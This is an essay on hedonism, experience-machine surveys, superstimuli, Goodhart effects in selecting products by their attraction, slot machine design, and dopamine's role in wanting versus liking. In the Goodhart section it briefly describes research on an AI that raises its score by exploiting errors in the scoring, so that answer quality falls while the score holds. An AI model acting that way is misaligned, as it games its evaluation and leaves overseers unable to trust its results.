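For decades philosophers treated the experience machine as a refutation of hedonism. In a 2020 survey, 77% of 1,642 philosophers still leaned towards not entering it and 13% towards entering (PhilPeople's *Survey Results*). The editors later wondered, in PhilPeople's *Editors' thoughts*, whether they should instead have asked what it would be rational to do.

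Hedonists reply that people refuse for reasons unrelated to what makes a life good. One possible reason is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard published an experiment that reversed Nozick's question. As The Chronicle of Higher Education described it, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want him to unplug you. De Brigard put three versions of this question to 72 American undergraduates, 24 per version.

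- When the story gave no details of real life, 54% chose reality.
- When they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 13% did.
- When they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50% did.

If people cared a lot about reality for its own sake, we might expect nearly everyone to choose Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. But the experiment was small, and the 13% result was three people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives that 13% as the result of reversing Nozick's question, without mentioning that the alternative was prison. De Brigard also never asked his students Nozick's original question, so there is no direct comparison. Reversing the story doesn't remove status quo bias either, because the bias now favours the machine.

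Dan Weijers tried to remove it in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He surveyed first-year marketing and philosophy students in New Zealand. Of the 79 who answered a version of Nozick's question, 66 (84%) chose reality. Another 77 read about a stranger named Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now pick one life for good, and the students had to say which was better for him, ignoring the effects on anyone else. About 55% chose the machine. Weijers thought that his fairer scenario gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

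*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), a set of slides for a later talk, divides the shift from Nozick's question to Boris's into steps. Removing irrelevant details moved about 16% of people towards the machine. Choosing for a stranger moved another 12%, and giving the stranger a past split evenly between the machine and reality moved 12% more. Only the last step changes the status quo in the story, although people may also be less attached to the status quo when they choose for somebody else. So status quo bias explains some of the refusals, but probably not most.

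Other people refuse because they distrust the machine. About a third of Weijers's students who refused gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as a worry that the machine would fail. He counted another tenth as overreacting because they found the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy fairly objects that artificiality was one of Nozick's reasons for staying out, so counting it as a mistake is odd. Professional training doesn't seem to help much. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr tested the idea that philosophers are immune to such errors and found evidence against it. By his count, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misread or embellished the story, compared with 39% of other people.

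Concern for others is harder to remove. Some people in these studies wrote that they had responsibilities, or that a girlfriend would be sad, although the instructions in the story were to set such things aside. Weijers asked 140 Americans online about a private machine that would contain enhanced versions of the people they loved. He too told them to ignore effects on others, and 42% said they should accept. He told another 101 people that their family and friends had already gone into machines, and that they would have no more contact with them whether or not they accepted. Of this group, 68% said they should accept. Weijers presented these results at a workshop, and his sample was larger than the student groups.

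His result shows how much other people matter to the answer. Hedonists can use it against the claim that people value reality as such. But it doesn't show that people value only pleasure, because the answers fit someone who values real friendship just as well as they fit a hedonist. If you want real friends and they have left for good, you have lost one of your best reasons to stay outside.

When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced Nozick's machine with a pill, the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. Their pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, so it is closer to Stock's pill than to the machine. Many people who refuse a false world may therefore be willing to accept an unearned pleasant mood.

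### A positive case for hedonism

In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) argues for hedonism on the ground that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it affects what their experience is like. Suppose a novelist dies believing that her last book is lost, and a stranger later finds it and loves it. It is hard to say how this could have made her life better for her, since it never affected her experience. A hedonist can say the same of a discovery that makes no difference to anybody's experience.

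Bramble's hedonism also takes account of variety, not just the amount of pleasure. He holds that a pleasure that only repeats an earlier one adds nothing to how well a person's life goes as a whole. He can therefore reject the future from *Value is Fragile* in which a mind replays its best experience for ever. He can also ask for the varied pleasures of love, learning and music without holding that love, learning and music are good in themselves. But on his view, a machine that supplied all those pleasures in sufficient variety would still give a person everything that matters for their own good.

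Matthew Silverstein defends hedonism by arguing that the wish to stay out of the experience machine comes from a desire for pleasure. On his account, pleasure shapes all our desires, including those that seem to be about other things. Even if he is right about our psychology, it doesn't follow that pleasure is the only good. Evolution may have given people their values because those values helped their ancestors reproduce, but few people would conclude from this that reproduction is the only good.

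### Comparing two lives that feel the same

Some critics of hedonism have accepted the complaints about Nozick's question and asked a different one. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) pointed out that Boris's two lives differ greatly in pleasure, so a vote for the machine doesn't show that reality is worth nothing. Suppose someone scores a life's enjoyment out of 10 and adds two points if the life is real. A real life with an enjoyment of 6 then scores 8, which is less than a machine life of 9 but more than a machine life of 6 or 7. This person would send Boris to the machine without being a hedonist.

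Rowland tested this by telling 81 people online that Boris would be equally happy in either life. This time 73 of them, or 90%, said he should choose the real one. Seven of the other eight either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The survey had no option for people who thought the two lives equally good, which is a serious fault. Rowland replies that participants had to explain their choices, and that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

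Another problem would remain even with a third box. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) point out in *Freebie Problem* that Boris gives up no pleasure by having the real life in this version. Somebody who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should therefore still choose it for him, because there is a 5% chance that reality matters too. This means Rowland's 90% could include many people who are almost hedonists. The result shows that people prefer reality when no pleasure is lost, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it. In Nozick's original question, people do have to give up pleasure for reality, which is why their refusals were impressive.

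Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, compares two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, one real and one in a machine. He asks which contains more well-being, not which anyone would or should choose. Hedonism implies that they are equal, so if the real life seems better for the person who lives it, that is evidence against hedonism. Someone who is 95% sure of hedonism should answer that the lives are probably equal, even if they would pick the real one to be safe. Lin claims only that the comparison gives some reason to reject hedonism, not that it refutes it. That seems about right, because the argument rests on a judgement that people can honestly fail to share.

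Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that moral concerns distort even this comparison. A real scientist helps the world, unlike one in a machine, so we may call the real scientist's life better when we mean only that it did more good. We can reduce this effect by choosing an example in which the outcome affects nobody else. Two retired men each spend a happy winter on a chess problem and die believing that they solved it. The first did, but the second made a mistake on the fourth move that nobody noticed. A reader who thinks the first man's winter went better for him has a reason to reject hedonism that doesn't depend on helping others. But a reader who feels strongly about the scientists and hardly cares about the difference between the chess players should take de Lazari-Radek and Singer's suggestion seriously.

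In a 2021 study, K. Inglis described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant high, like heroin, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% of the people she surveyed, at a Chinese university, called this a good future that we should want. Of these experiments, hers comes closest to the outcome people fear from an AI told to maximise pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that some people may have imagined the machine as boring or disgusting, although by definition nobody in it would be bored. Others may have been judging whether it was moral to do this to everyone. The result is therefore weak evidence that hedonism is false, but much stronger evidence that people don't want someone to build that future for them, though it comes from one university.

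### Whether virtual experience is the same as the machine

Many enjoyable activities already take place in virtual worlds, and Nozick's argument does not apply to all of them. In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that virtual things are real. A virtual castle is a pattern of data in a computer that has real effects on the people who use it. He also argues that life in a virtual world can in principle be as good as life outside one, although present technology leaves out much of what the body can do, such as eating and touching.

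Chalmers points to several differences between virtual worlds and Nozick's machine. Players normally know they are in a virtual world, so they needn't have false beliefs about where they are. They decide what to do next, whereas Nozick's machine runs a programme that its user chose in advance. They can also meet other people. Somebody can accept these points even if they disagree with Chalmers about whether a virtual castle is really a castle. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) questions whether people care about reality at all, using the example of Second Life, an online world whose users find meaning and fulfilment in what they do there. On Chalmers's view, those users already have some of the reality they care about.

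Suppose four friends spend an evening trying to beat a dragon in an online game and succeed on the twelfth attempt. The dragon is not real, but the plan they work out and the help they give one another are. Beating the dragon is also a real achievement, just as winning a game of chess is. An objective-list theorist can therefore value the evening for its friendship and achievement as well as its pleasure, and a desire theorist can say that the friends got what they wanted.

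Now suppose that the other three players were bots with human names, and that the game had secretly weakened the dragon after the eleventh defeat. The evening might feel the same to the one human player. A hedonist would say that it was equally good while it lasted, though finding out later could spoil it. The other theories can explain why the player might feel cheated, apart from any lost pleasure, because the player had no companions and won partly with the game's help. The deception is the problem, since plenty of people knowingly play against bots on an easy setting and enjoy it.

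These examples also show that we can learn little about something's value from whether it is virtual. A video feed of real people doing real things can leave the viewer with nothing to do except watch, while a game set in an invented world can demand skill, planning and loyalty from its players.

### What a hedonist would say about the feed

A hedonist has no objection to Stock's pill, but has good reason to object to a product that holds people's attention without pleasing them. In the earlier example, the two-hour session gave 240 points of enjoyment in total, while the forty-minute one gave 280. A hedonist would also count the eighty minutes that the shorter session leaves free. If the viewer spent them on something she rated only 3, they would add another 240 points, bringing her total for the evening to 520, compared with 240 for the longer session.

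Later effects also count. The hedonist Jeremy Bentham held that people should judge a pleasure partly by whether it leads to further pleasure or to pain. A late night on the feed may leave the viewer tired at work, while an evening with friends may lead to many more such evenings. So a hedonist can criticise Tuesday evening without claiming that friendship or music has any value beyond the enjoyment it brings. That criticism would not apply if the clips were as pleasant as anything else she might have done and left her with no less pleasure later.

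## How products come to attract people more than they benefit them

Hedonists and their critics can both object to a product that keeps people using it for hours without giving them much pleasure. It is less obvious why companies would make one, since customers are free to leave. One explanation is that people respond to signals that used to accompany something good, and manufacturers can supply the signal without the good thing. The idea comes from experiments on birds.

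### Gull chicks and the red rod

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch on the lower half. A newly hatched chick pecks at the patch, and the parent brings up food. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues held model gull heads in front of chicks and counted the pecks. They varied the shape and colour of the bill and found that the chicks' favourite looked very little like a gull. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) describes it as a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip.

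Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus, because it triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural thing does. Tinbergen also showed that an oystercatcher will try to sit on an egg far too big for it. Superstimuli can arise without a human designer. A cuckoo chick has a large, colourful mouth and begs intensely, and small birds may feed it partly because it stimulates them more than their own young do.

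Later researchers corrected parts of the gull story. In an early experiment with patches of different colours, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen attributed this to having shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he adjusted his figures. Machteld (2013), a former student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, reports that ten Cate found discrepancies between the original data sheets and the published versions.

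*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) repeated Tinbergen's experiment with replicas of his models. When the researchers showed the model with the red patch more often than the others, the chicks lost interest in it and it did not get the most pecks. When they showed every model equally often, it did. Tinbergen had guessed this result correctly, but he had never run the experiment he later described.

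His explanation of the rod has less support. He and his colleague A. C. Perdeck thought that a crouching chick first sees its parent's bill from below, so the red patch looks long and thin. Ross-Smith found little support for this in tests on a related species. The explanation also doesn't account for the white rings, or for why chicks of some species whose parents have no patch also peck hardest at unnatural objects. She found some evidence that the rod resembles food, since chicks preferred food that was red, thin or striped, but she couldn't rule out that the chicks' preference for the rod is an accident of the nervous system.

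The rod is therefore not simply an exaggerated bill. Someone who tried enough objects might find a very strong stimulus without knowing why it worked. But the response may fade, because chicks quickly adjusted their pecking with experience, and older chicks responded better to realistic heads.

### Yudkowsky's argument from chocolate bars

Yudkowsky applied the idea to consumer products in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (March 2007). He began with reports that at least three people had died after playing online games for days without rest, and asked how a product could become so absorbing. His answer has three steps.

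Evolution gave people a taste for sugar, salt and fat because in the ancestral environment these tastes usually indicated nourishing food. A chocolate bar appeals to these tastes more strongly than any food available then, but without the nourishment. Competing companies have a reason to keep making their products more tempting, even after the products have started to harm people. Yudkowsky supposed, for example, that a game 5% more addictive than its rival might take half the rival's customers. Companies have no equally strong incentive to make a chocolate bar healthy, because buyers cannot taste how healthy it is.

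The second step is a little too simple. Honey is about 80% sugar, more than a chocolate bar, and hunter-gatherers prize it, but they have to find a nest and risk being stung to get it. The chocolate bar is new partly because it combines sugar with fat and salt, and partly because it costs very little and is sold at shop tills.

In a trial published in 2019, the physiologist Kevin Hall and his colleagues kept 20 adults on a hospital ward and gave them two weeks of ultra-processed food and two weeks of minimally processed food, in random order. The meals offered contained similar amounts of calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 calories a day more on the ultra-processed diet but did not find its meals significantly more pleasant. This is good evidence that food can attract people more without being more enjoyable. It also suggests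 that sugar, fat and salt do not fully explain the attraction. Participants ate the ultra-processed meals faster, so texture may have mattered.

Writers disagree about whether a superstimulus has to be bad for people. LessWrong's definition requires harm to survival, reproduction or some other important goal. *The age of superstimuli*, a 2018 blog post that extends Yudkowsky's argument to phone notifications, newspapers and films, requires only a large effect on thought or behaviour. The second definition is more useful because the first includes the harm that the argument is supposed to prove. One of Yudkowsky's readers mentioned a theory that music is a superstimulus for speech. If that is right, the three friends who spent Thursday evening learning a song enjoyed a superstimulus without being harmed by it.

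The third step, competition, depends on what buyers can judge. People stop going to a restaurant once they find that it makes them ill, so a restaurant gains little by being tempting but unsafe. Competition on temptation does the most damage when the harm comes late or is hard to trace to one product. A reader of the essay hoped that games would become safer as well as more addictive, since killing customers is bad for business. Another replied that deaths are bad for the industry but not necessarily for a single company, which can profit from a more entertaining game with a higher death rate if it takes its competitors' players. Someone else pointed out that legal liability for the deaths would change that calculation.

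### How much value is lost by selecting for pull

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Goodhart first stated in 1975 about monetary policy. A small model shows how bad the results can be.

Suppose a shop can stock only one of 1,000 products. Each product has a value V, the good it does the buyer, and a pull P, its power to attract buyers. Pull is given by P = V + X, where the error X covers everything that attracts people without benefiting them. To begin with, value and error are independent, and both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with an average of zero. A product with a value of 0 is therefore average, not necessarily useless. The shop stocks the product with the most pull.

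If value and error both have a standard deviation of 1, pull has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's pull is about 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to differences in pull, so on average value makes up half of the winner's pull, or about 2.3. If the shop could have selected for value itself, the winner's value would have averaged about 3.2.

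If the error instead has a standard deviation of 3, the variance of pull is 1 + 9 = 10, and value accounts for only a tenth of it. The winner has a pull of about 10.2 and an expected value of about 1.0. The shop has lost more than two thirds of the value it could have had, but its choice is still better than the average product. Choosing from a million products would improve the result further.

| How the shop chooses | Winner's expected value, 1,000 products | Winner's expected value, 1,000,000 products |
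|---|---|---|
| By value itself | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| By pull, error with standard deviation 1 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| By pull, error with standard deviation 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| By pull, heavy-tailed error | 0.1 | under 0.01 |
| By pull, error with standard deviation 3 that tends to be high when value is low (correlation −0.5) | −0.6 | −0.9 |

An error is heavy-tailed if extreme cases are much more common than under a bell curve. In the table, the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², so one product in 10,000 has an error above 100. The product with the most pull is then almost always one with an extremely large error, and its value is close to that of a product picked at random. A wider choice makes this worse because it includes more products with extreme errors.

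Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. If the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher pull brings the expected value back to the unselected average, though not below it. They study chatbots trained on human ratings, which developers usually penalise for moving too far from their original behaviour. They show that with heavy-tailed errors this penalty doesn't guarantee a good result. They also tested two models that score chatbot answers and found that the scores looked light-tailed, so the problem may not affect systems like these.

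Selecting for pull brings value below average only if products with high pull tend to have low value. In the normal model, the winner's expected value has the same sign as the covariance of value with pull, which equals the variance of value plus the covariance of value with error. In the last row of the table, the covariance of value with pull is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Products with large positive errors tend to have low value, so the shop does worse on average by choosing the product with the most pull than by choosing at random.

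A designer can create this relationship. Suppose she starts with the winner from the first example, whose value and error are both 2.3. Each change she makes adds 3 to the error and takes 1 from the value, so pull rises by 2. After three changes, pull has risen from 4.6 to 10.6 and value has fallen to −0.7. If she looks only at pull, all three changes look like improvements. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about an AI that can raise its score either by answering well or by exploiting errors in the scoring. Once exploiting errors raises the score enough, the AI can let the quality of its answers fall with little effect on its score.

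### Gambling machines

Slot machine designers have made trades of this kind. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll drew on fifteen years of fieldwork in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012), which explains how the machines keep people playing. An anonymous review of the book on Astral Codex Ten, *Your Book Review*, lists the main changes. Within about two decades, the machines went from a sideline to the source of 85% of casino profits.

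Slot machine designers began by making games three to four times faster, replacing levers with buttons and mechanical reels with video screens. One manufacturer, Bally, aimed for 3.5 seconds a game, or about 1,000 games an hour. At that speed, somebody who bets 50 cents a game stakes over $500 an hour and loses about $50 of it if the machine keeps 10% on average. Designers also replaced coins with cards, which saved time and made the money feel less real.

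Slot machine designers then changed what players see. A machine with three mechanical reels of 22 symbols each hits a given jackpot about once in 10,648 spins (22 × 22 × 22). In a digital machine, a computer picks a random number and a program translates it into symbols, so designers can assign many numbers to a losing symbol and very few to a winning one. The reels look the same, but the odds of the jackpot can fall to one in 20 million. Designers can also assign more numbers to the losing symbols next to a winning one, so the winning symbol often stops just above or below the line. According to the reviewer, a machine whose odds matched its appearance would pay out 185% of what players put in.

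On a 50-line slot machine, a player can bet a cent on each line, win 20 cents on one of them and lose 30 cents overall. The machine still plays the sounds and flashing lights of a win. In 2010 the psychologist Mike Dixon and his colleagues measured how much new players sweated and found that these "losses disguised as wins" aroused them about as much as real wins, and more than ordinary losses.

Near misses provide a more direct test of attraction without enjoyment. In an experiment published in 2009, Luke Clark and colleagues had 40 volunteers play a simple slot machine and rate each result. People found near misses less pleasant than clear misses, but when they had chosen their own symbol for the spin, near misses made them keener to continue. Jeffrey Pisklak and colleagues reviewed this research in 2020 and ran their own experiments, but found little sign that near misses actually made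 people play for longer.

Many of the heaviest players had stopped caring about the prize. Blas Moros's notes on *Addiction by Design* quote a woman who said she played "to stay in that machine zone where nothing else matters", not to win. Players in this state lose track of time and forget their worries and even their bodies. Some told Schüll that they disliked winning because it broke the rhythm, and some jammed the buttons down so that the machine would keep playing without them. After four days of trying to lose all her money, one woman, Sharon, came home to sleep, found three nickels in her bedroom, and drove back to a casino to lose them too.

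A slot machine player in the zone gets immediate feedback and clear rules, as in the flow that Csikszentmihalyi described, but needs hardly any skill. Unlike a game of chess, a session has no natural end until the money is gone. The anonymous reviewer calls the zone "dark flow" and admits to seeking it by scrolling through social media.

It is harder to say whether these players enjoy themselves. Someone with a frightening life may find the zone a great relief, and relief is a benefit even if the harm outweighs it. In that case the problem is partly the second gap, enjoyment without further value, and not simply that the player was fooled. Schüll's fieldwork also focused on people with serious gambling problems, whose experience differs from that of a tourist who loses $20 and enjoys the lights. It shows what the machines can do to some players, but not how many are affected or which feature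 is responsible.

### Whether willpower runs out

To explain why people don't just say no, Yudkowsky argued that resisting a temptation uses mental energy from a limited supply, and that a superstimulus probably drains it faster than the temptations people evolved with. Many psychologists believed in such a supply in 2007. In a famous 1998 experiment, Roy Baumeister and his colleagues asked hungry students to eat radishes and leave some fresh chocolate biscuits alone. These students gave up on an impossible puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students who had been allowed the chocolate kept going for about 19.

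Large replications have since put this in doubt. In 2016 a team led by Martin Hagger ran a standard test of the theory in 23 laboratories, with 2,141 people. Using self-control on a first task worsened performance on a second by only 0.04 standard deviations, too little to tell from chance. Defenders complained that the first task had not been demanding enough. Kathleen Vohs, who had worked on the theory for years, then led a test in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people and tasks chosen in consultation with experts. The effect was 0.06 standard deviations, again too small to tell from chance. The tasks were short, so people's resolve may still weaken after a whole day of temptation. But the results give little support to Yudkowsky's idea of a supply of self-control if it is meant to run down within minutes.

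Yudkowsky's argument still holds with a weaker premise, that resisting temptation is unpleasant or sometimes fails. In one laboratory experiment, people doing a tedious task could be tempted to stop and read a story. Between a quarter and a third of them preferred not to have the story available, and virtually all of these people resisted when it was available anyway. Their preference makes sense if resisting is unpleasant, whether or not it uses up willpower. Yudkowsky had wondered whether a shop sign advertising ice cream makes even people who walk past worse off, and for some people it probably does.

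Other readers doubted that saying no is so hard, since plenty of people eat sweets and pizza in moderation. Their point limits the argument to some people and some products but doesn't refute it, because obesity rates have still risen in most rich countries.

### Avoiding temptation in advance

People can also avoid temptation instead of having to resist it. Robin Hanson, who ran the blog where Yudkowsky's essay appeared, replied that someone who finds chocolate too tempting can choose to work where there is no vending machine. He expanded on this in *Bias on Self-Control Bias*, arguing that restricting people's choices does not help those who know their weaknesses and can commit themselves in advance. He cited a model by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin in which, under realistic conditions, poor self-control leads to severely harmful addictions only if people are partly unaware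 of it. One of Yudkowsky's readers had never bought *World of Warcraft*, to avoid the temptation. If enough potential addicts did the same, the most addictive games would lose sales.

Hanson's reply therefore depends on whether people anticipate the problem. In 2009 Loran Nordgren and his colleagues published four experiments suggesting that many do not. *Step away from the cookie jar!* (Jarrett, 2009) explains that people who have just eaten overestimate how well they will resist food later. *People who think they are more restrained are more likely to succumb* (Yong, 2009) adds that people who overestimate their self-control therefore expose themselves to more temptation and give in more. But Hanson later added a theoretical paper from 2011 which found that people who fail to learn how much self-control they have end up underestimating it. Someone who never keeps biscuits in the house,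 for instance, won't find out that they could have left them alone.

It is also hard to tell who wants help. A post on Econlib, an economics website, argued that people with disapproved habits say they want to change partly because others expect them to. A drunk who says he was a fool gets some pity and can carry on drinking. People's willingness to pay to restrain themselves is better evidence. In a trial in the Philippines, published in 2010 by the economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, smokers could deposit money that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% of those offered the account signed up. But some smokers clearly did want to quit, since people who were offered the account were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than people who were not, and a surprise test after a year found a similar difference.

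People who know their weakness still need a way to restrain themselves. A commenter on Hanson's post imagined two ice cream shops, one of which charges a very high price to help its customers hold back. The customers approve of the expensive shop but give in and go to the cheap one, and the expensive shop closes. Hanson agreed that markets sometimes fail to supply such restraints, and he favoured rules that make commitment easier over rules that take options away. Many casinos keep a list of people who have asked to be refused entry, and some offer cards with a spending limit that the gambler sets. A game designer Schüll interviewed compared such measures to "seatbelts that you can refuse to wear".

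A restraint on one temptation also has to cover the next most tempting thing. One of Yudkowsky's readers solved a gaming problem by having a very slow computer. Games took so long to load that complaining about them on forums seemed more attractive. The forums then took up too much time as well, and the reader was no longer sure about the hours spent on blogs.

Commitment works best for people who expect to give in, can decide beforehand, cannot easily reverse the decision and have no close substitute within reach. It also works better when the tempting product is separate from anything they need. A gambler can live a normal life without entering a casino, but the woman who watched clips for two hours on Tuesday probably uses the same phone to arrange Thursday's practice.

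## How the brain can want something more without enjoying it more

In 1953 James Olds, at McGill University in Montreal, noticed that a rat kept going back to the spot in its enclosure where he had passed a small electric current into its brain. He and Peter Milner built a box with a lever that let rats switch on the current themselves, and the rats pressed it over and over. Olds and Milner published the result in 1954. Rats will even choose this stimulation over food and water, according to *Dopamine and Beyond*, a 2022 review. The wire in the idea of wireheading comes from these experiments.

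The rats had shown only that they would work for the current, not that they enjoyed it. A person may likewise keep scratching a mosquito bite after it stops being enjoyable. Scientists and journalists soon wrote of "pleasure centres" in the brain anyway, which seemed natural because animals and people usually work for things they enjoy.

People with electrodes in their brains can describe what they feel. In 1964 the psychiatrist Robert Heath reported that stimulating the same general region caused varying degrees of sexual arousal in 54 patients. Yet researchers still disagree about whether stimulation there gives pleasure or only a craving for more stimulation, as *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* (2013) notes. They are also unsure exactly where Olds placed his first electrode. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) says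 that an x-ray showed its tip in or near the septum, but nobody definitively confirmed this.

Later experiments with drugs pointed to dopamine, a chemical that some neurons in the midbrain release into regions further forward, including the nucleus accumbens. Animals given drugs that block dopamine stopped working for food. The neuroscientist Roy Wise and his colleagues suggested that the animals no longer got pleasure from food. Wise later withdrew the idea, but by then newspapers were calling dopamine the brain's pleasure chemical.

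### How to tell whether a rat likes something

The usual tests of reward measure how much an animal eats or how often it presses a lever. These tests measure wanting, and they indicate liking only if animals want things exactly as much as they like them. To check that assumption, a researcher has to measure how the animal reacts after receiving a reward it didn't have to do anything to get.

Newborn babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Apes, monkeys and rats react similarly. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, used these reactions to measure liking in rats in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998). They put a thin tube into each rat's mouth and ran in one millilitre of liquid over a minute. A mirror under the transparent floor let a camera film the rat's face from below. They then watched the film in slow motion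 and counted tongue movements and paw licks as signs of liking, and gapes, chin rubs and flailing forelimbs as signs of disgust.

These reactions depend on more than sweetness. Rats normally dislike water three times as salty as the sea, but *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) describes how rats deprived of sodium react to it as favourably as to sugar. Rats also start gaping at a sweet flavour if it has made them ill.

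However, this method can't establish whether a rat consciously feels pleasure. Berridge and Robinson put "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks to show that they mean processes that can occur without conscious feelings. The method also works only for tastes. It can't be used to study the enjoyment of solving a puzzle, for example, because rats have no known facial expression for that.

### Rats without dopamine

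Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. Twelve ate nothing voluntarily during the first round of tests, which ended 17 days after surgery. They would have starved without tube feeding. Rats in this condition can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food right in front of them. When sugar solution ran into their mouths, the twelve showed as many signs of liking it as healthy rats, and more for a strong solution than for a weak one.

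These reactions seem to have been more than reflexes. A rat whose forebrain has been disconnected still licks at sweet tastes and gapes at bitter ones, but it can't learn to gape at a sweet taste that has made it ill. Berridge and Robinson gave eight of the rats a new sweet drink three times, and followed each drink with an injection that caused nausea. The rats learned to gape at it, as healthy ones did, which suggests that they were still using their forebrains to judge the taste. In another test, the sedative diazepam made sugar more pleasant to rats both with and without dopamine.

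The samples were small. The twelve rats had lost 90% of their dopamine in the main part of the striatum (the larger structure that includes the nucleus accumbens) and 74% in the nucleus accumbens, and only three had lost over 99% in both. One of those three still licked at the drink that had made it ill, though it also gaped. But experiments with dopamine-blocking drugs support the same conclusion. One laboratory had reported that such a drug gradually reduced liking, but when it re-examined this with Berridge's group, they could not reproduce the crucial evidence.

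### More wanting, the same liking

Raising dopamine increases wanting without changing liking. Berridge and colleagues describe rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar and had separately learned that a signal meant sugar was coming. After an injection of amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, which raises dopamine there, the signal made the rats press much harder, but they showed no more signs of liking the sugar than before. Mice with a mutation that leaves extra dopamine between their neurons also want sweet rewards more without liking them more.

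Electrodes can also increase wanting without increasing liking. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated rats in a part of the hypothalamus where rats will also press a lever to receive current. The current made the rats eat eagerly, but their faces showed no increase in liking and, if anything, more disgust. If an electrode in a person's brain worked the same way, a wireheaded person would be unable to stop pressing the button and might not enjoy it.

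Researchers have found only a few sites in the brain that increase liking. The best-known is in the nucleus accumbens and takes up about a cubic millimetre, less than a tenth of the structure. An opioid drug injected there doubles or triples a rat's signs of liking for sugar. The same drug injected almost anywhere else in the nucleus accumbens makes rats eat more without liking the food more. A second such "hotspot" lies in a neighbouring region, the ventral pallidum. The two seem to work together, since blocking opioids in one can cancel the extra liking produced in the other. The extra eating from the accumbens injection is harder to cancel.

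*Liking, Wanting and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016) describes the brain systems for wanting as large and robust, and those for liking as smaller and more fragile. If products act on the brain in a similar way, a designer who tries thousands of random changes may find more that increase wanting than liking. This is a guess, because these experiments used drugs and electrodes, while a video reaches the brain through the eyes and ears.

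### Prediction errors

Other researchers think dopamine is mainly involved in learning. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first the neurons fired when juice reached the monkey's mouth. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, they fired at the light and stopped responding to the juice, which presumably still tasted good. When the juice failed to arrive, their firing dipped.

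This pattern closely matches a quantity from machine learning called the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

A state is a situation the learner can recognise, such as "the light is on". V(state) is the total reward the learner expects from then on, and r is the reward it has just received. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. δ is positive when things turn out better than expected, negative when they turn out worse, and zero when they go as expected. After each step, the learner adds a fraction of δ to V(state).

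Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1, nothing follows it, and the learner corrects its estimate by a tenth of each error. The light starts with a value of 0, so the first drop causes an error of 1 and raises the light's value to 0.1. The second causes an error of 0.9 and raises the value to 0.19. After 22 drops, the light's value is about 0.9, and the juice causes an error of only 0.1. If the light comes on at unpredictable times, the light itself now causes an error of nearly 0.9. A missing drop would cause an error of −0.9.

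Now take a video feed in which half the clips are worth 1 and half are worth 0, in random order, with γ = 0.9. The viewer can't tell what kind of clip is next. In the long run V settles at about 5, because 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5. A good clip then gives

δ = 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.5

and a bad one gives

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5.

The viewer has learned exactly how good the feed's clips are on average, but can't tell whether the next one will be good, so every clip is still a surprise. If the title always showed whether a clip was good, the viewer would be surprised when reading the title, not when watching the clip.

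| Feed | Average worth of a clip | Learned value V | Prediction error for each clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every clip worth 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Nine in ten worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.9 | 9 | +0.1 or −0.9 |
| Half worth 1, half 0 | 0.5 | 5 | +0.5 or −0.5 |
| Every clip worth 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

The best feed in the table produces no prediction errors, so prediction errors are a poor guide to how good a feed is. They also don't explain why an unpredictable feed would be hard to leave. Good and bad surprises cancel out, so a learner that chooses by V would be indifferent between the last two feeds. If r measures enjoyment, this learner would leave either feed for anything it expected to enjoy more. Something else must cause any gap between attraction and enjoyment.

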